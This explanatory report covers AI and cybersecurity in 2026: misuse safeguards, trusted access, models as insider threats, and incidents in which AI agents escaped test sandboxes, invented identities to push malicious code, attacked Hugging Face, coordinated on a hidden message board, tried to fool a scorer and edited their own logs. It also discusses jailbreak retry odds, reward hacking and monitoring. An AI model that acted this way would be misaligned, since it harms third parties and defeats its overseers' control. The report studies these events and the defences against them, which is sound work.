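For much of 2026, models improved at hacking without a visible increase in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably by late September. On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was still warning of a future rise. He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

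Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that lets a model plan and run an attack, much of it originally meant for companies that test their own defences. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

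The NCSC thought that neither the methods nor the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker could not already obtain. But attacks had become cheaper and more persistent. A program can search everything, learn immediately from its failures and run against many targets, so it may find in minutes a forgotten key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The programs are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, and the NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

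This is very different from Zero Energy, where the models had to invent techniques. Attackers do not need the best models while so many organisations are easy to break into. The NCSC found them using either cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. A developer can try to detect resellers, who hide their customers from its account checks, but however good its safeguards are, it cannot stop attackers from running open models on their own computers.

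Recognising an attacker from a request is also becoming harder. In a study of people who misused its models, Anthropic found that the most dangerous differed from the rest in the techniques they asked for. It expects this difference to become a weaker sign as the techniques spread. It expects a better sign to be the software that attackers build around a model so that the model can carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. Anthropic saw such software in a spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025.

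### When safeguards stop the defenders

OpenAI protects Astra against misuse in layers. The company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers that look for dangerous requests, and searches its records afterwards for customers to cut off. In tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusal, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be

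$$1-0.915^8 \approx 51\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers may catch requests that the model fails to refuse. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

Stricter safeguards get in the way of honest customers, as Hugging Face discovered in July while investigating the breach of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers.

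Hugging Face, which did not yet know who had attacked it, complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the safeguards blocked the company's own forensic work. The complaint turned out to be accurate, because OpenAI had been running the attacking models without its usual classifiers in order to measure their full ability.

The blocked requests were not simply the result of a badly made filter. If a responder and an attacker send the same text, a filter that reads only the text has to treat them alike. Suppose that a share p of such requests comes from attackers, that helping one attacker does harm H, and that helping one defender does good B. Blocking them all is better than allowing them all if

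$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If H is nine times B, the provider should block requests when more than one in ten comes from an attacker. It may then turn away almost nine defenders for every attacker. The provider can do better only by learning something else about the sender, such as who they are.

### Trusted access

Developers' main safeguard is trusted access, in which they check who a customer is and then allow work that they refuse to the public. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way in April. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through its trusted access programme, Daybreak Blue. It did not publish the admission criteria when it announced this plan, so companies could not tell in advance whether they would qualify.

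Members get a substantially different product. OpenAI's published results for Astra on the V8 flaws describe the model with Daybreak Blue access, so members can use it to write working attacks and find out which flaws in their own systems are dangerous. Everyone else gets a model with safeguards that OpenAI expected to cause more friction than it ultimately wants. The company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work, and even long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

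Trusted access helps with the problem Hugging Face met, but only for defenders who are already members. A company that applies on the weekend of a breach needs an answer within hours, which leaves the provider little time to check who is asking. Small organisations, which often have the weakest defences, may never apply. Members' accounts also become targets, because an intruder who takes one over gets the unrestricted model, as does a dishonest employee with a legitimate login. Illegal resellers are already in business, so such accounts would be valuable. A provider therefore still has to monitor its trusted customers. Some of them will dislike this, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems.

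Even with the best models, defenders face limits that attackers do not. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. A defender whose agent crashes a machine has caused an outage, while an attacker can simply move on to another target.

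Trusted access also gives defenders less of an advantage as open models improve. Brockman wrote in August that open-weight models only months behind the best at hacking were already available, and that he expected the next one to make the threat significantly worse. His post linked to GLM-5.3, which is from the same family as the model Hugging Face had used to rescue its investigation.

### Removing the knowledge from training

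A developer that publishes its weights cannot use trusted access, because it has no accounts to check. It can instead leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This is likely to work less well against hacking than against biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product. The omitted material is also easy to find, so anyone who downloads the weights could train the model on it.

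Filtering the training data affects every user alike, so the developer does not have to decide whom to trust, but it also makes the model less useful to defenders. A company that used the model to read the logs of an attack would not have to get its requests past a provider's filters, though the model might be worse at recognising what the attacker had done.

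## The model as an insider threat

Filters, refusals and account checks protect against people who want to misuse a model. They do little when someone asks for something harmless and the model does damage while carrying it out. Security staff know an older version of this problem as the insider threat, which is harm from someone who already has legitimate access. In Bishop's example, an accountant edits the firm's books to hide a theft, and a firewall does not help because the firm gave the accountant a login. Insiders can also cause harm without being dishonest, by making mistakes or by losing their passwords to an outsider who then acts in their name.

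Models that work as agents now have the same kind of access. A company may give an agent credentials to its code and servers and let it run for many hours without anyone reading each step. The definition covers such a model if "someone" can include software.

### Employees and models

| | Employee | Model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money, a grievance or outside pressure; none if the harm is a mistake | Usually the assigned task; in some tests, an aim that conflicts with the user's instructions |
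| Speed | Works office hours, at a pace colleagues can follow | Works without a break, faster than people can review |
| Copies | One, perhaps with accomplices | As many as the company runs |
| Vetting | References, background checks, a trial period | Thousands of trials before release, though the model may recognise a trial |
| Deterrence | Dismissal, prosecution, loss of reputation | None of these, but the developer can retrain it |
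| Inspection | The employer sees actions, not thoughts | The developer can read its written reasoning and replay the same moment many times |

Rare faults matter more when a model runs as many copies. Every copy has the same flaws, whereas an employer who catches one dishonest clerk learns little about the next. An agent that misbehaves in one run in a thousand will do so about a hundred times in a hundred thousand runs.

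A model comes closest to a disloyal employee's motive in what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, when it pursues a goal of its own against the user's instructions, such as protecting another model. In the company's earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios of blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In most of the real incidents of 2026, by contrast, the models were trying to finish the job they had been given.

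### Planning for a compromised employee

A company cannot prove that an employee will never steal, blunder or be tricked, so it limits the damage any one employee can do. Employees can access only the systems their jobs require, large payments need two signatures, and logs record who did what. AI developers have the same reason to limit their models, because they want to give the models important work but cannot prove that the models will behave well. The argument is attractive because developers can act on it without first settling why a model might misbehave.

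By 2025, some developers had begun to plan for the model as an insider threat. Shah and colleagues proposed treating a model as an untrusted insider. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* examined what the company called sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from that summer's models was not significant. The report did not cover threats in which people's intentional harmful actions are central.

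In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the argument to all companies that use AI, including those that buy it from a supplier. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Nadella writes that a company remains responsible for what a model does on its behalf, whatever the supplier's assurances. He says companies should therefore "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He compares models to insiders because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without being malicious.

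Nadella's main technical demand is that the controls on what a model can access and do sit outside the model. This applies a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and the model cannot alter, and no model should be the only check on its own work. He wants companies to disclose failures promptly to the people affected and to tell the industry which controls failed.

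The essay argues that companies must be able to read a model's reasoning, but its approach does not depend on that reasoning being honest. Having one model watch another does not solve the problem, because a company can end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque system is used to check another. This advice is sound, and much of it is familiar to anyone who has run a corporate network, but it leaves open how much authority to give a model in the first place. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, adds that how capable a model is and how much to delegate to it are separate questions. A bank does not let an analyst sign for its treasury account just because the analyst is brilliant. Most companies that deploy AI settle both questions in a single step.

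Nadella sets aside "the hard problem of alignment". Microsoft had taken up part of that problem a month earlier, in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, so the conduct of its models is not yet evidence for or against the code. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

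### The test that reached real people

AISI encountered this problem in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges. It gave seven models a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, trouble was more likely because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so that the agents could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

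In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

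The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access key that another developer's agent had left in public view, opened accounts with outside services and put attack code on a publicly accessible server. That set-up did not work. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, whereas employees who conspire rarely do so with strangers from a rival firm. Later agents found and used the accounts that Mythos 5 had left behind.

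AISI's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. But the institute acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the evaluation in real time.

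AISI had opened the connection itself, so no model escaped from a sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved despite having all the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary with models that had been through alignment training. Most employers also assume, usually safely, that their staff don't need to be told this.

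AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding checks that every task is solvable and live monitoring that can block an agent. AISI arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the incident.

### What the replays found

Unlike investigators of a human insider, AISI could rerun the events. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without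 internet access.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Several other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions, though for some of them the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

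Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was part of the exercise, citing evidence that did not support this. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a decoy, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which favoured continuing. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, because a model that reaches convenient conclusions finishes more tasks. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

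To find out how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 further simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while none of the other six models exceeded 8 per cent. The Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. If Astra believed the scenario was fake, its attempts do not show that it would attack a real party, though it still should not have gone beyond what it had permission to do.

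### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

The day after AISI's alarm, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident. Irregular had meant to run its hacking tests without internet access and told the models they had none. A configuration error gave the models access anyway, and the fictional target in one test happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate it. OpenAI says the model appears to have mistaken the site for part of the simulation.

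Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI described the incident on 4 August. It paused the tests, notified the affected parties and added safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access and who must be told if something goes wrong. Both incidents were separate from the breach of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

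Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers' models. Anthropic has reported four involving its own models, all in tests built by one outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error put them on the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these incidents were to find. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The company discovered the fourth, which dated from January 2026, only in August, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Employers have no comparable record of what their staff did and thought, but a developer with such a record can still miss an incident if it doesn't search the right part.

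A human equivalent would be a burglar-alarm tester who breaks into a stranger's house because their firm supplied the wrong address. Most of the blame belongs to the firm, unless the tester noticed signs that it was the wrong house and carried on. Anthropic thinks something like this may have happened in its own cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also accepts that telling a model it had no internet access may have led the model to doubt that the systems it saw were real.

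Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still holds if the environment differs from what the testers expected. Testers must also check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the challenge has a solution and monitor the model as it works. Inside the company, a new classifier looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

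### Ordinary errands

Anthropic's next report weakened the argument that these incidents might reveal little about an agent doing office work because hacking tests invite aggressive behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on their own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the United States.

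The cases described in detail arose in tasks such as web research, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests. It described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

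In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If it had gone through, detectives could have wasted time on it and a grieving family might have heard of a new lead.

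Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. According to the Korean summary, it also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. The company thought that stating more clearly what each task allowed might have prevented some of the failures, but said it could not depend on careful instructions alone because unclear tasks come up every day in real use.

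### Where the analogy misleads

An insider-threat programme for people looks for signs of hostility, such as debts, a grudge or contact with a competitor. A model that invents identities to complete a task shows none of these. The model that broke into the real website apparently did not know that it was doing harm, so Shah and colleagues would probably call this a mistake rather than misalignment. Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because it gave the right answer when asked but did the wrong thing when working. This would be hypocrisy in a person, but in a model it may mean that alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this explanation but could not confirm it.

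This gap weakens a developer's most promising advantage over an employer, the ability to read the insider's reasoning. A monitor that looks for an intention to do harm may find none if the model has already convinced itself that no real people are involved. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident. In the replays, models mentioned possible harm to real people in 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. A monitor therefore also needs to check actions against a written statement of what the task allows, as Anthropic now asks of its partners.

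Retraining can change a model's inclinations and correct every copy at once. A company can discipline or dismiss an employee, but it has no equivalent way to correct its whole staff. Anthropic showed how strongly training affects conduct by deliberately making a model worse. It trained the model on 80 flawed exercises from its real training material that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

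Better training should improve conduct by the same route, and the newer Claude models do look better. In the 100 simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI's caution seems right. People behave well during a trial period at work, and even that is a better test than these simulations because it lasts for months and takes place in the actual job.

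### Limiting reach and changing aims

The probability that an agent does damage in a given run is roughly

$$P(\text{damage}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{controls fail} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Alignment work makes a model less likely to attempt an attack. Security work makes an attempt less likely to succeed, by limiting what the model can reach and by catching it in time. Suppose that controls stop 99 of every 100 attempts. A model that attempts an attack in 60 per cent of runs then succeeds in 0.6 per cent, and one that attempts it in 0.3 per cent succeeds in 0.003 per cent. Without any controls, the better-behaved model would succeed in 0.3 per cent of runs, so in this example good conduct alone reduces the risk about as much as good controls alone. The attempt rates come from simulations built around this behaviour, and ordinary work should produce far fewer attempts.

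The two factors are related, however. A model whose reasoning makes an attack look innocent is more likely to get it past a monitor. Controls can also fail because the model treats them as problems to solve. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated challenges, it was usually because of a practical obstacle, whereas newer Claude models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. An access limit is also a practical obstacle, so it works only until the model finds a way around it, and a more capable model will find more ways. Anthropic says more generally that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place".

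Security measures have the advantage that engineers can check them without knowing the model's aims. They can confirm, for example, that a network blocks outgoing traffic. AISI (2026) accordingly holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". This is achievable for a hacking test, where the agent rarely needs outside access, and there is little excuse for anything less.

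Permissions are harder to rely on when an agent's job is to use the web. Anyone may fill in a police tip form, so ordinary permissions would not have kept Haiku 4.5 from doing so. Anthropic could have kept the agent offline or required a person to approve every form, but approvals would have taken up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If Anthropic wants an agent that can submit forms by itself, it has to train the agent to recognise which forms to leave alone.

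## The Hugging Face incident and the response to it

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Several groups of OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs, starting more than six weeks earlier, but nobody connected them in time. The incident shows what can go wrong when different people are responsible for how models behave and for keeping systems secure. It led OpenAI to start writing a single procedure for both.

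### The break-in

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Two OpenAI models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, each running as many separate agents. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams, and never meant to release it.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and then used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and staff messaging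 system. They went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

The agents coordinated the attack through a message board that they had improvised inside the software service. At OpenAI's invitation, METR investigated the attack with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

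### Who knew what

The message board began during ordinary training, before the hacking tests. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left a note in the software service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way onto the internet and were telling others how to use it.

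| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders at OpenAI | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network and using the software service to communicate | The on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
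| 5 July | Leaders of OpenAI's security response | An intruder had administrator control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | It published what it knew and said it had told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
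| 19 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone was using internal credentials in an unusual way | They traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI realised the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

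OpenAI describes the people who noticed the behaviour in late May only as "an internal team", so it is unclear whether they worked on safety or on security. The people who responded on 27 June were following up an alarm from a cybersecurity tool, and they correctly identified the message board. Eight days later, the leaders of the next security response still did not know that the board existed or why it was important. Knowledge also failed to pass from one security investigation to the next, so the division between safety and security cannot be the whole explanation.

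### When to stop the test

By late May, OpenAI had enough information to justify an investigation, though probably not a halt to all the training involved. The team had seen agents communicate and reach the internet without permission to do either, which was already a breach of security in Bishop's terms. But an agent looking for a missing file is much less serious than an attack on another company, so closing the route while looking for other cases would have been proportionate.

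From 27 June, anyone able to see all the evidence would have had a strong case for stopping the test. An observation from late May showed that agents had already got past the limits on their internet access. Nobody could therefore rely on the sandbox to contain a group of agents that were now looking for weaknesses, sharing what they found and running without the usual filters. This should have changed how responders read the 27 June alert, which was easy to explain on its own because a test of hacking ability is likely to produce network scans. Stopping the test would have delayed some results, but OpenAI could have run it again later.

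On 5 July, the responders could act without the earlier evidence because they had found that an intruder controlled an important internal service. As security staff normally do after a break-in, they took the service offline, preserved the evidence, cancelled the credentials, blocked the route and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps repaired the service but left the agents just as likely to look for another way out. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

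A halt on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, because the research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. In July its agents built a new board after the rebuild removed the old one. OpenAI would have needed to use the pause to find out why agents with separate tasks were working together, a question for alignment researchers at least as much as for network engineers.

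OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on 26 August, which differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. Its technical report says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The second wording is right about 27 June and even more clearly right about 5 July.

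OpenAI could perhaps also have recognised its own part in the attack sooner after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI already knew that an intruder linked to its hacking tests had controlled an internet-connected service. When it read about an attack by an unidentified AI agent, it asked only whether it was a victim. The delay probably did little further damage at Hugging Face, which had contained the attack, but OpenAI's agents were meanwhile breaking into more of OpenAI's own network.

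### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward its trainers have set. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns reward, which can include cheating. In one example from its records, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

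The second cause was a set of tasks that agents could not solve but had no good way to abandon. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

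Some of the 198 may be solvable, though ExploitGym's creators had suspected that a few tasks were impossible. The number also reflects both difficulty and time, because a stuck agent works longer and has more chances to find the board. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. To measure the models' maximum ability, it had let some of them reason for far longer than its commercial products allow, which also gave them more opportunity to misbehave.

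OpenAI believes the improvised cooperation grew out of legitimate training. It trains models to divide up work using an official tool, and some agents learned to look for other ways to cooperate when they did not have it. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the training run that OpenAI examined, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that counted only how often agents communicated would have missed the change.

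Once agents could talk to each other, some adopted goals from agents they did not know. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Others refused, one because the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking". So models in the same situation could recognise the limit and respect it, but too few did to prevent the attack.

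The first public explanation of the motive was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking Hugging Face.

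### How much monitoring would have helped

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but had not turned it on for these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This estimate relies on hindsight, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and improved the monitor specifically to catch those kinds of behaviour. Good results on the same incident are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a new kind of misbehaviour. The finding that the monitors were not running is more useful, because it was clear without hindsight that monitors cannot catch misbehaviour when they are not running.

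An early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. A monitor might have given them better evidence, because it reads what agents write about their plans, while a network alarm shows only unusual traffic.

OpenAI had tested its monitoring on another model by replaying cases in which that model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged into other machines its user controlled and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do either. This resembles the early stages of the Hugging Face incident closely enough to make the "low severity" label questionable, though it may have been harmless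 in context.

The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which made the monitor's job easy, but they also tried to edit the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that an agent had successfully disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Monitors need to use records that the agents cannot alter.

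The monitoring also adds an overhead of about 20 per cent of computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That gives a company a financial reason to leave some work unmonitored, most likely the work that looks safest. Before July, that might have included work in an isolated test environment.

### One procedure for safety and security

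OpenAI published its first announcement under "Security" on its website. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue", and later concluded that models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The technical report says that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that responding to it can require people who work on alignment, safety, security and the later stages of model training.

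The main practical change is that monitors now alert researchers and security engineers together. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

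Under the new rule, on-call staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they had in effect needed a reason to stop it. This change is probably the most valuable part of the response, because the people on call rarely have all the facts. A security engineer may see an ordinary network scan where an alignment researcher sees agents cooperating against instructions, and they can now pause the test without first agreeing on which it is.

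The events of 19 July give some idea of how much time the rule could save. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's internal secrets, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool, and took full control of a server. If the alert had counted as severe and staff had received it within the target time, the rule would have required a pause by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

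False alarms could weaken the rule. METR reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one run out of 10,000, an experiment with 30,000 agents would produce about three false alarms. Staff who handle many false alarms may start dismissing alerts too quickly, especially when colleagues are waiting for the results. OpenAI would then need a better monitor or a firm standard for the evidence needed to dismiss an alert.

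For less severe cases, OpenAI is developing thresholds that tie each kind of behaviour to a required response. The behaviours include trying to get around a boundary, cooperating with other agents or runs without authorisation, and bypassing another company's security controls. The first two had occurred by late May, and all three by the time of the Hugging Face attack. A second set of rules will specify which teams must take part and who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders or approve a restart. The power to approve a restart would have been relevant on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed hacking tests after repairing the software service but before understanding why agents had attacked it.

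During its two-week training pause, OpenAI attacked and strengthened its own research environment, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It delayed its largest planned run for longer because it wanted more evidence of alignment as well as stronger security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

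The consequences outside OpenAI were more limited. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models and published its technical report. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an official investigation into this and other incidents.

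### Finished and unfinished changes

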